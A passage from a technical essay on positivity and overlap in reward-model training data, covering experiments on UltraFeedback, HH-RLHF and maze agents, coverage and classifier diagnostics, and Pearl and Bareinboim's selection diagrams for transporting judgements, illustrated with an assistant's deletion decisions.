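Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, whose version of positivity the previous section set out, ran two experiments on text. The first used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with scores from 0 to 5 for several qualities. They picked truthfulness ($z_1$) and instruction-following ($z_2$), and defined the correct reward as

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4} z_1 + \tfrac{3}{4} z_2.$$

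The response with the higher $r$ won each comparison. The training data contained only the texts and the winners, so the reward model had to learn the qualities and their weights from these.

If one response is better on both qualities, it wins with any positive weights, so only comparisons in which the qualities conflict give information about the weights. Suppose response A is one point more truthful than B but one point worse at following instructions. With weights of 0.25 for truthfulness and 0.75 for instruction following, A's reward is 0.5 lower than B's, and B wins. A model that had learned the weights swapped would choose A.

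The researchers built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons. In each set, they fixed the correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following. They tested each model on new comparisons with the same correlation and on shifted comparisons in which the two qualities always conflicted.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar cases | Accuracy on shifted cases |
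|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The shifted cases are harder even without any correlation, so the effect of the correlation is measured by the drop down each column, which is 6.7 points on shifted cases and 1.7 on familiar ones. Someone who looked only at familiar cases would hardly notice the problem. The third row is the most realistic, because the two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole.

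Positivity nearly failed in this experiment but did not, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of comparisons with a conflict is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. That share is 50% at a correlation of 0 and about 14% at 0.9, or about 2,150 of the 15,000 comparisons. Enough data of the same kind would therefore determine the weights, and the experiment does not cover the case where there is no evidence at all.

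### Labellers with two objectives

Their second experiment includes that case. It uses HH-RLHF, a dataset in two parts with noticeably different prompts. People judged how helpful the responses were in one part and how harmless they were in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels so that every comparison was labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar choose how often the labeller's objective matched the type of prompt, from 50% (no connection) to 100% (the original arrangement).

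Three reward models were trained on 30,000 comparisons at each setting. All three received the text and the labeller's objective, but not the prompt type.

The base model feeds all its inputs, including the objective, into a single network. The multihead model first turns the text into an internal representation, a list of 512 numbers, without using the objective. It then passes this list to one of two smaller networks, or heads, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The idea is that a text's properties should not depend on what the labeller is looking for.

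The adversarial model adds a third small network, which tries to guess the labeller's objective from the internal representation. When objective and prompt type usually match, a good guess means that the representation contains the prompt type. Training therefore has two opposing aims:

$$\min_{\theta, w_0, w_1}\ \max_{\phi}\ \; L_R - \lambda L_{adv}$$

$L_R$ is the error in predicting preferences, and $L_{adv}$ is the error in guessing the prompt type. Training adjusts the guesser's weights $\phi$ to improve the guesses, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ that produce the representation to make the guesses worse while keeping the preference predictions good. The heads have weights $w_0$ and $w_1$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two errors. If this works, the representation loses the prompt type but keeps the information that matters to the judgement.

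The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a helpfulness verdict on a prompt from the harmlessness part.

| Objective matches prompt type in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

At 90%, about 3,000 of the 30,000 training comparisons were mismatched, and the adversarial model learned the most from them. Its lead over the multihead model was 0.8 points at 50%, where there was no connection to remove, and rose to 2.7 points at 80% and 2.6 at 90%. The multihead model was already 2.9 points ahead of the base model at 50%, so some of its lead at higher percentages does not come from removing the connection. Separate heads seem to be a better design for two objectives in any case.

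At 100%, all three models score below 55%, where guessing would score 50%. The two more elaborate models lose their advantage and do slightly worse than the base model, although on matched cases they still score 67.9% and 68.4%, against 64.1% for the base model.

The reason is that $L_R$ sums over the training comparisons, and at 100% none of them pairs the helpfulness head with a prompt from the harmlessness part. If the representation keeps the two types of prompt apart, the helpfulness head can give any output on harmlessness prompts without changing $L_R$. The adversarial penalty can push the two types together so that the head treats them alike, but this assumes that helpfulness works the same way for both, which no training comparison can confirm. The penalty may even do harm by removing features that reveal the prompt type but also matter to the verdict, such as whether a request is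 dangerous.

At 100%, positivity fails strictly for the combination of objective and prompt type. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say only that it is "likely" to fail for the underlying features. Some prompts in the harmlessness part may closely resemble ordinary requests, which could be one reason the models did slightly better than chance.

### Predicting what an agent will pursue

Researchers had mostly found out what a model would do by training it and observing the result. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict it from the training history. Their agents learned to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Brown and Young trained twelve agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second object, for a total of 12 + 12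 × 8 = 108 agents.

The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The objects included one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on, which brought the total to 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent had 100 attempts at each pair. Positivity fails strictly for most of these tests. For example, an agent that has only found red crosses has no evidence about whether a blue cross is better than a red ring.

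Most such agents behaved consistently. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, using a formula like that of the Bradley-Terry model, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. On average, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This average also includes 190 agents that trained with unrewarded objects in the maze.

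Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, although blue and red had more influence than the diamond shape. This is the opposite of the 89% preference for colour that Langosco and colleagues found. The two experiments used different networks, images and colours, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed how much such details can matter, so neither result establishes a general rule about neural networks.

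Agents also continued to value features of their first object after training on a second object that lacked those features. If the two objects shared a feature, its value grew, and the second object's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

To predict these effects, Brown and Young replaced the network, which has 4.8 million weights, with a list $w$ of ten numbers. An object with features $\phi$ has the value $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where the table $S$ describes how strongly each feature registers and how far training on one feature carries over to others. The agent reaches a lone object with probability $p = \sigma(v)$. Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates training by adjusting $w$ step by step to increase

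$$J = p + \tau h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The first term rewards success and the second rewards some remaining randomness. Since $\log\frac{1-p}{p} = -v$, the derivative of $J$ with respect to $p$ is $1 - \tau v$. Training therefore raises the value of the goal until it reaches $1/\tau$ and then stops. If training runs that far, the result is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot Sw}{\lVert S^T\phi \rVert^2}\, S^T\phi.$$

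A simple case shows how this produces the effects of early training. Suppose all features register equally and independently, every value starts at zero, and $1/\tau$ is 2. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a red ring, "red" already contributes 1, so "red" and "ring" split the 1 still needed to reach 2. "Red" ends at 1.5, "ring" at 0.5, and "cross" stays at 1. The agent will tend to choose a blue cross over a blue ring, even though its latest training rewarded a ring.

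With 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of cases that were not near-ties. The figure was 79.03% on a version of the measure that disregards attempts in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used for fitting, but the method's error barely rose on held-out training histories. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the method also predicted the two-stage agents much better than chance. Ignoring the order of the two stages reduced accuracy surprisingly little, from 87.71% to 87.10%.

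Brown and Young used one type of network and one training algorithm, and ran each training history with a single random seed, so their results do not show how much an agent's preferences would change on a second run. Differences between runs were the main source of variation for Ramanauskas and Şimşek.

### Whether a predictable answer is correct

In all these experiments, the design of the network, the way it received images, earlier training or the random seed settled what the training data had left open. Machine learning researchers call a learner's tendency to favour some rules over others its inductive bias. A stable bias lets us predict the result but gives no reason to think the result is right. The CoinRun agent is very predictable once we have watched it play a few levels, and it has the wrong goal. The agents with coins in the last fifth of each level generalised correctly, but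 we know this only because the designers had decided that the coin was the goal. In the maze tests, nobody had decided whether a blue cross or a red ring was the right choice, so there are no correct answers to compare the results with.

The same holds for the assistant that learned about deletions from 1,000 cases with backups. Suppose a developer found that networks trained on these cases almost always learn Rule 1, which ignores backups. The developer could then predict that the assistant will approve requested deletions even when no backup exists, but a person would still have to judge whether it should. The developer could use the prediction to choose which cases to ask about.

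## How can one tell that a factor never varied?

A developer who has a list of factors can find many gaps by counting, but researchers often skip this step. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, the review cited earlier, found that only 20 of 79 studies reported checking for positivity violations, and that 11 of those 20 never mentioned positivity explicitly.

### Counting combinations

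The simplest check is a table of how many source cases have each combination of factor values. For the 1,000 judged deletions, the count would be zero in both rows without a backup. Counting one factor at a time would also reveal this gap, but only the table of pairs would reveal the gap in the earlier variant where backups exist exactly when users request deletion.

An empty cell does not prove that the combination is impossible. If a combination has probability $p$ in the source, then $n$ independent cases will all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

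$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: at 95% confidence, a combination absent from $n$ independent cases may still have a frequency of up to about $3/n$. For 1,000 cases the limit is 0.3%. At that frequency, it would take about 33,000 cases to collect 100 examples, so more data of the same kind may be a slow remedy even for a random gap.

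The rule assumes that the observations are independent. Suppose the 1,000 deletions came from ten machines, each of which either always had backups or never did. Then there are only ten independent observations of backups, and up to 26% of such machines might lack them. The rule also applies only to a single combination chosen in advance. Someone who finds 100 empty cells and wants 95% confidence about all of them at once needs a limit of about $7.6/n$. The rule cannot show that a gap is structural, because the limit is always above zero.

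A full table of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, but only 180 pairs of values from different factors, so software testers often count pairs or triples instead. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, cites studies in which one or two parameters caused most software failures. Value judgements may well depend on more factors at once. Coverage also falls quickly as the combinations get larger. Tests that engineers at Bombardier Transportation wrote by hand covered 78.6% of two-way combinations on average, but 57% of three-way and 13% of six-way ones.

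Someone must decide which combinations are possible before computing such a percentage. Kuhn and colleagues describe a driving simulation that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry roads under sunny skies, but no snow under sunny skies. An analyst who assumes that the data contain every relevant combination will find nothing missing. A program that reads the possible values off the 1,000 deletions will likewise find only one value for backups and report full coverage. Someone has to enter "no backup" as a possible value or supply a second dataset that contains it.

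### Comparing the source with the target

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for comparing two datasets. Let $S^t$ and $T^t$ be the sets of $t$-factor combinations that occur in the source sample and the target sample. The coverage difference is the share of target combinations that the source lacks:

$$\frac{|T^t \setminus S^t|}{|T^t|}$$

It is 0 if the source contains every target combination and 1 if it contains none. The table gives its value for the two versions of the deletion example.

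| Source | Single factors | Pairs | Share of target cases off-support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup in every case | 0.25 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Backup exactly when requested | 0 | 0.5 | 44% |

The measure weights every combination equally, however common it is. Both sources therefore score 0.5 on pairs, although one leaves more than twice as many target cases uncovered.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the measure predicts errors by training a network on upright handwritten digits and testing it on rotated ones. The paper describes each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map of images that another network had learned. The network was much less accurate on images with an uncovered pair of factor values. At a rotation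 of 45 degrees, it classified 18% of these images correctly, compared with 49% of the covered images.

Coverage did not guarantee accuracy, though, since accuracy on covered images was only 21% at 90 degrees. The coverage difference also tracked overall accuracy poorly. It was 5% at 30 degrees, where accuracy was 75%, and 7% at 75 degrees, where accuracy was 20%. The reverse quantity, the share of training combinations missing from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell, but it is irrelevant to positivity. Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error in initial experiments that left out the learned map, the only factor sensitive to rotation. A developer who left backups off the list would get an equally uninformative score.

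### Classifiers and weights

With many factors, most cells of any table are empty. An alternative is to mix equal numbers of source and target cases and train a classifier to tell them apart. This requires target cases, but nobody has to judge them. If $c(x)$ is the probability that a case $x$ came from the target, then

$$w(x) = \frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)} = \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

Weighting the source by this $w$ would make it resemble the target. Where the source has no cases, $c$ is 1 and $w$ is infinite.

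The classifier's overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose there are 1,000 source deletions, all with backups, and 1,000 target deletions, 200 of them without, and that requests are equally common in both. The best classifier assigns every deletion without a backup to the target and everything else to the source. It is right in 1,200 of 2,000 cases, or 60%, which looks close to guessing even though a fifth of the target is off-support. The cases to examine are those with $c$ near 1.

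Weights can mislead too. In medical studies, the estimated probability of receiving the treatment is called the propensity score. As Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, explain, scores near 0 or 1 produce extreme weights, so that a few patients can dominate the result. A common rule of thumb is to discard patients with scores outside the range 0.1 to 0.9. But a combination missing from the source has no cases to weight, and in the deletion example every source case has the same unremarkable weight of 0.8. The only warning is in the average:

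$$E_S[w] = \sum_{z:\,P_S(z)>0} P_T(z) = 0.8$$

With full coverage the weights would average 1, and the shortfall of 0.2 is exactly the off-support share. Analysts who rescale their weights to average 1 can no longer see this shortfall.

An extreme score doesn't prove that a relevant combination is missing, either. Matsouaka and Zhou note that one can arise by chance in a small sample, or because the model includes variables that strongly predict the treatment but are unrelated to the outcome. For example, a classifier might separate test logs from real ones by their date format. But a classifier given whole logs can sometimes reveal a factor nobody had listed. If it relies on a line recording the snapshot, a developer who reads the logs with the most extreme scores may notice that backups differ between the test and real logs.

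### Simulating the bias

These checks detect poor overlap but do not measure how far it distorts an estimate. Maya Petersen and colleagues proposed a way to do this in "Diagnosing and responding to violations in the positivity assumption" (2012). It uses a simulated world in which the analyst knows the right answer:

1. Fit one model of how treatment depends on people's characteristics, and another of how the outcome depends on both.
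2. Pretend that these models are correct, and calculate the true effect in the world they describe.
3. Generate many datasets from the models and apply the estimator to each.
4. Subtract the true effect from the average estimate. The difference is the estimated bias.

In the version of the transplant example where every critical patient received a transplant, suppose the fitted outcome model implies that transplants make no difference. The simulated death rate without transplants is then 50%. Inverse probability weighting gives about 10%, so the estimated bias is about −40 percentage points. But an estimator that also assumed transplants make no difference would show no bias, whatever would happen to critical patients without a transplant. The diagnostic can therefore reveal a bad estimator, but a finding of no bias is only trustworthy if the outcome model is right where there are no data.

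In simulations of this kind, Shaw (2025) warns against the shortcut of copying each person's recorded treatment along with their characteristics. Every copy of a person then has the same treatment, so positivity fails in the simulation even if it holds in reality.

### Describing a gap in words

A list of scores does not tell a developer what is missing. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, designed an algorithm called OverRule that describes the region of overlap in short logical rules:

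1. Scatter random points evenly over all possible combinations of the listed factors. Find a short rule that keeps at least a chosen share of the real cases, such as 98%, and as few of the random points as possible.
2. Among the cases that satisfy this rule, estimate the probability of belonging to each group. Mark the cases where every group's probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.1.
3. Find a second short rule that approximately reproduces the marks. The groups overlap where both rules hold.

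For the 1,000 deletions, step 1 alone should return a rule like "a backup exists", which keeps every real case and removes half of the random points. This step needs no target cases, only a column for backups with both values listed as possible. It also guards against a weakness of methods that compare only two groups, which can give a middling probability to a case unlike anything in either group and so make it appear to lie in the overlap.

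Oberst and colleagues tested the first step by deleting records and checking whether the rules described the gap this left. In artificial data with 22 yes-or-no features, they removed every record that had two particular common features, about a quarter of the total. With a wide enough search and a requirement to keep at least 97% of the real cases, the algorithm found the gap in every run. In hospital records, they removed all men with cardiac arrhythmia, about 5% of patients. The final rules described this gap in 50% to 88% of runs, depending on the share of cases they had to keep.

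The hospital rules also described many other gaps. One was the absence of pregnant veterans, which makes sense because 80% of the veterans in the data were men. Most of the others involved pairs of rare features and were probably accidents of sampling. For example, no patient in the sample had taken both of two particular antibiotics. Someone who knows the subject still has to judge which gaps in such a list are accidental.

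Data cleaning can easily create this problem. In the hospital test, to make the search manageable, Oberst and colleagues first removed 118 features that were present in fewer than 1% of patients, together with every patient who had one of them. This made all 118 features constant in the remaining data and deleted the columns that would have shown they were constant.

Decision trees offer another readable description. The method in *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly splits the cases on the factor whose average differs most between two groups, relative to its spread. It then removes splits that are not statistically significant and flags the final branches where the groups overlap too little. If the groups were source and target deletions, it would split first on whether a backup exists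 and flag the branch without backups.

Such a tree can miss a gap that exists only in a combination of factors. Suppose the source has backups exactly when users request deletion, which they do 60% of the time. In the target, 60% of cases have requests and 60% have backups, independently of each other. Each factor is then equally common in both populations, so the tree stops before its first split. Yet 48% of target cases have a request without a backup or a backup without a request, and neither combination ever occurs in the source. A table of pairs would show this.

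### Why raw text almost never overlaps

Positivity requires only that a probability not be zero. Many statistical guarantees need a stronger condition, strict overlap, which keeps the probability of belonging to either group above some fixed $\eta$:

$$\eta \le P(T=1 \mid x) \le 1-\eta$$

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that requiring two groups to overlap becomes very demanding as the number of recorded factors grows, even if each factor varies freely in both groups.

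This happens because small differences add up. If many independent yes-or-no features are each present in 50% of source cases and 55% of target cases, every combination is possible in both populations, so positivity holds. Yet a classifier that counts the features present can distinguish the populations with 69% accuracy for 100 features, 94% for 1,000, and almost 100% for 10,000.

This accuracy limits how much overlap there can be. For any case, the best possible guess is right with probability $P(T=1\mid x)$ or $1-P(T=1\mid x)$, whichever is larger. Under strict overlap neither exceeds $1-\eta$, so no classifier's accuracy can exceed $1-\eta$. An accuracy of 94% therefore rules out any $\eta$ above 0.06. D'Amour and colleagues also show that the share of cases whose probability lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ is at most $(1-\text{accuracy})/\eta$. If a classifier is 99% accurate, at most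 10% of cases can lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Low accuracy, however, does not prove that overlap is good, as the classifier with 60% accuracy showed.

The main theorem limits how much the averages of $p$ factors can differ. For two groups of equal size,

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \big|\mu_0^{(k)} - \mu_1^{(k)}\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\Lambda}{p}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)} - 4\right)}.$$

Here $\mu_0^{(k)}$ and $\mu_1^{(k)}$ are the averages of factor $k$ in the two groups, and $\Lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the factors' covariance matrix in either group, which measures how strongly the factors vary together. For independent yes-or-no factors, $\Lambda$ is at most 1/4, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the limit is $1.33/\sqrt{p}$. The average difference in frequency can therefore be at most 13 percentage points with 100 factors and 1.3 with 10,000. Moving from source to target requires only that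 $P_T/P_S$ be bounded above, but this raises the 1.33 only to 1.41. The restriction loosens if a few underlying variables drive most of the variation, because $\Lambda$ then grows with $p$.

Text has so many features that two collections of it nearly always differ in some of them, such as length, vocabulary or formatting. A classifier given the raw text will therefore show poor overlap almost everywhere, whether or not a relevant factor is missing.

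D'Amour and colleagues discuss avoiding this problem by requiring overlap only in a summary of the factors that contains everything the outcome depends on. Latent positivity rests on the same idea. For a reward model, the obvious summary is the network's internal representation of the text. But if every training case had a backup, training does not push the network to represent whether a backup exists. It may then represent requested deletions with and without a backup almost identically. A classifier given only these representations cannot tell them apart, so the diagnostic indicates good overlap even though training included no deletions without a backup.

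The adversarial reward model described earlier is an extreme case because its training deliberately hides the type of prompt, which improves the measured overlap without adding any labels. A test on the text finds gaps everywhere, while a test on the representation may miss the gap that matters. Developers could run both and read the cases that only the text test separates, although there may be many.

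### Connectivity of preference data

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, propose a measure specifically for comparisons. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of score functions that a reward model could learn, and let $\Delta f$ be the difference between the scores that $f$ gives to two responses. The connectivity of the training comparisons is

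$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{E_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\text{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)}.$$

The numerator measures how much two score functions differ on the training comparisons. The denominator measures how much they differ on test cases, using the variance between responses to the same prompt. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all pairs of functions in $\mathcal{H}$. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains scores for both Rule 1 and Rule 2, that pair has a zero numerator and a nonzero denominator in the deletion example, so connectivity is zero. The definition uses only the texts and the set of score functions, so it requires no new judgements.

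Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback prompts, with a stronger reward model supplying the correct answers. The margin in the table is the typical gap between two responses' scores.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
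| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that emphasise safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, have the lowest connectivity to these general-purpose prompts and the lowest accuracy. SHP does better than both despite its smaller margin. But PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity, and UltraFeedback outperforms SHP, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to larger margins. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margin. In their experiments on artificial data, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

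The result also depends on $\mathcal{H}$. These reward models learned only weights on features from a fixed language model. If the features did not encode backups, no two score functions in $\mathcal{H}$ could differ on them, and connectivity could be high despite the gap.

### Whether the missing factor is relevant

A diagnostic can show that a combination is missing, but not whether that combination matters. In a table of counts, a date format that never occurred gets the same zero as a case with no backup that never occurred, even if only the backup matters.

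Disagreement between models is a partial test for a factor that never varied. A developer can train several models on the same judgements, keep those that do equally well on new source cases, and compare their verdicts on target cases. If the models disagree about deletions without backups, the judgements did not determine the verdicts on those cases, and a person should review some of them.

Agreement is much weaker evidence, because models trained the same way tend to share an inductive bias and could all be wrong. Rare exceptions are also easy to miss. Only one of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 agents was exceptional, and a random set of ten would have had about a 2% chance of including it.

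Disagreement can also be a false alarm. If the date format never varied, the models had no data from which to learn to ignore it, and they may respond differently to a new format. Deliberately searching for models that disagree produces more false alarms. If the set of possible models is flexible enough, then for any off-support case some pair will fit the source equally well and give opposite verdicts, as in the two-worlds proof. The search then finds every gap in the source data without showing which ones are relevant.

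All of these methods fail if nobody recorded the factor. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*, which covers combining a few human labels with many model predictions, warns that diagnostics cannot fully protect against gaps defined by unobserved characteristics. If neither the source descriptions nor the target logs contain any trace of backups, no table, classifier or reward model can distinguish a deletion with a backup from one without. Whoever set up the test machines and remembers the snapshots is most likely to notice the gap.

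## What does a selection diagram say about transport?

A developer who notices that every test machine had a backup still has to decide what the 1,000 judgements imply about machines without one. That depends on how the two populations differ, particularly whether people in both would judge the same case the same way. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) describe selection diagrams, which are graphs for stating assumptions about such differences, and give rules for working out which results carry over. They focus on experiments but note that the method also applies to purely statistical findings, such as how often people accept a certain kind of deletion.

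### Arrows and blocked paths

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly affects. For the deletion example, let $A$ be 1 if the user asked, $B$ be 1 if a backup exists, and $J$ be 1 if a person judges the deletion acceptable. If both factors matter, the graph is $A \to J \leftarrow B$, which stands for the equation

$$J = f(A, B, U_J).$$

Here $U_J$ stands for all the unrecorded influences on the judgement, such as how cautious the person is. The function $f$ can have any form, so drawing an arrow assumes very little. Leaving one out is a stronger assumption because it removes a variable from the equation, as omitting the arrow from $B$ to $J$ would remove $B$.

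The expression $P(y \mid do(x))$ means the distribution $Y$ would have if someone set $X$ to $x$ in every case. It can differ from $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of $Y$ among cases where $X$ is $x$. In the heart transplant example, the death rate is 50% under $P(y \mid do(x))$ and 54% under $P(y \mid x)$.

To find out which variables are independent, Pearl and Bareinboim use a test called d-separation. Suppose we hold some variables fixed, meaning that we compare only cases where they have the same values. The fixed variables block a path between two others if either of these is true:

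- The path runs through a fixed variable $M$ as a chain ($\to M \to$) or from a common cause ($\leftarrow M \to$).
- Two arrows on the path collide at a variable ($\to M \leftarrow$), and we have fixed neither $M$ nor anything that $M$ affects.

If the fixed variables block every path between two variables, those two are independent given the fixed ones. A pair of coins illustrates the rule for collisions. The two tosses are independent, but if we learn that at least one coin landed tails and then see heads on one, we know the other is tails.

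### What a missing selection node means

A selection diagram starts from a causal graph that the source and target populations share. For each variable, the analyst adds an arrow to it from a selection node $S$ if its equation, or the distribution of the unrecorded influences on it, might differ between the two populations.

The snapshots on the test machines changed how backups come about, so the deletion diagram needs an arrow $S \to B$. It may also need $S \to J$, even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if 30% of the people who judged the source cases think a request is enough without a backup, and 60% of people in the target do, then the distribution of $U_J$ differs and the diagram needs that arrow too.

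If no selection node points at a variable, the analyst is assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations. All conclusions about transport depend on these assumptions. An analyst who is unsure about a variable can add a selection node to it, which is safe but leaves fewer shared mechanisms to support transport. If every variable has a node, the analyst is assuming no shared mechanisms and has to study the target population from scratch.

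Pearl and Bareinboim leave aside differences that come only from how someone picked the cases. If a developer had taken ordinary logs and thrown out those without backups, the gap would be the same. Throwing out cases that people disagreed on would be worse, because it would also distort the judgements that remain.

### The transport formula

Suppose researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older. They have no trial in New York, but they know its age distribution. Let $X$ be the treatment, $Y$ the outcome and $Z$ a person's age group, and let $P^*$ stand for probabilities in New York, the target. The diagram has one selection node, pointing at age. Then

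$$
\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(x)) &= \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z \mid do(x)) \\
&= \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is ordinary probability, and the second holds because a treatment cannot change anyone's age. The third replaces New York's age-specific results with those from Los Angeles. This step relies on the diagram, which shows that once the researchers set $X$ themselves, the only path from $S$ to $Y$ runs through age, and holding age fixed blocks it. If the outcome occurs in 30% of treated younger people and 10% of treated older people, and younger people make up 70% of Los Angeles but 50% of New York, the formula gives 20% for New York, compared with 24% in Los Angeles.

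Reweighting can be a mistake. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, nobody recorded age, and $Z$ is language proficiency, which depends on age but has no effect on the treatment or outcome. If the cities have the same age distribution but New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older instead, the unadjusted result may be wrong. The recorded data can look the same in both situations, so choosing the right formula requires knowing why the cities differ.

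### What the completeness results guarantee

Many diagrams are too complicated to work through by hand. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Transportability of Causal Effects*, gave an algorithm that decides whether an effect is transportable under a given diagram and, if so, returns the formula. It splits the effect into parts. For each part, it checks whether the source experiment's result applies unchanged or whether observations from the target are enough to compute that part. If neither works for some part, the algorithm stops.

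Bareinboim and Pearl proved that the algorithm is complete: when it fails, no other method can succeed without further assumptions. The proof constructs two models that fit the diagram and agree on the source observations, on every possible source experiment and on the target observations, but disagree on the effect in the target. In the simplest case, $X$ and $Y$ have a hidden common cause and a selection node points at $Y$. Under both models, $Y$ is 1 in every observed target case. But if someone set $X$ to 1 in the target, $Y$ would always be 1 under one model and only half the time under the other.

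*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) describes exactly which patterns in a diagram prevent transport. Their *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments* extends completeness to several source populations with limited experiments.

These are worst-case results, because a diagram restricts only which variables affect which and which mechanisms may differ. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that assumptions about the shape of a relationship may allow more results to carry over. The earlier assumption that losing a backup can never make an unacceptable deletion acceptable is one example.

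### Three diagrams for the deletion example

We assume for now that requests, backups and judgements have no hidden common cause. Judgements then have the same distribution whether we set a factor or observe it, so we can drop the do-operator. We want $P^*(j \mid a)$, for example the share of requested deletions in the target that people there would accept.

In the shared-rule diagram, backups affect the judgement and the only selection node points at backups. Holding $A$ and $B$ fixed blocks the path $S \to B \to J$. If requests also trigger backups, there is a second path, $S \to B \leftarrow A \to J$. Fixing $B$ opens the collision on this path, but fixing $A$ blocks it again. Judgements for each combination therefore carry over, and

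$$P^*(j \mid a) = \sum_b P(j \mid a, b)\,P^*(b \mid a).$$

The different-judges diagram adds a selection node pointing at the judgement. Suppose the source had covered all four combinations, and people there rejected every requested deletion without a backup. The target is a company that can regenerate most of its files automatically, so its staff may see no harm in such deletions. They would accept 80% of requested deletions if they judge as people in the source did, and 100% if they don't mind missing backups. The source judgements and the target's logs, which record requests and backups but no judgements, are the same in both cases, so the analyst would have to collect judgements from the company's staff to find out which is true. Pearl and Bareinboim would call $P^*(j \mid a)$ "trivially transportable", but only because they assume that the analyst can observe the outcome (here, the judgement)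 in the target.

In the irrelevant-backup diagram, no arrow runs from $B$ to $J$. The selection node still points at backups, but no open path leads from there to the judgement once we fix $A$. The formula therefore reduces to $P^*(j \mid a) = P(j \mid a)$, so Rule 1 follows and the 1,000 cases are enough.

| Diagram | Formula | Source with backups only | Source with all four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
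| Shared rule | $\sum_b P(j \mid a,b)\,P^*(b \mid a)$ | one term missing | computable |
| Different judges | none from source judgements | not computable | not computable |
| Irrelevant backup | $P(j \mid a)$ | computable | computable |

We cannot tell from the 1,000 cases which of these diagrams is right. The cases contain no judgements from the target, and no variation in backups that could reveal an arrow from $B$ to $J$.

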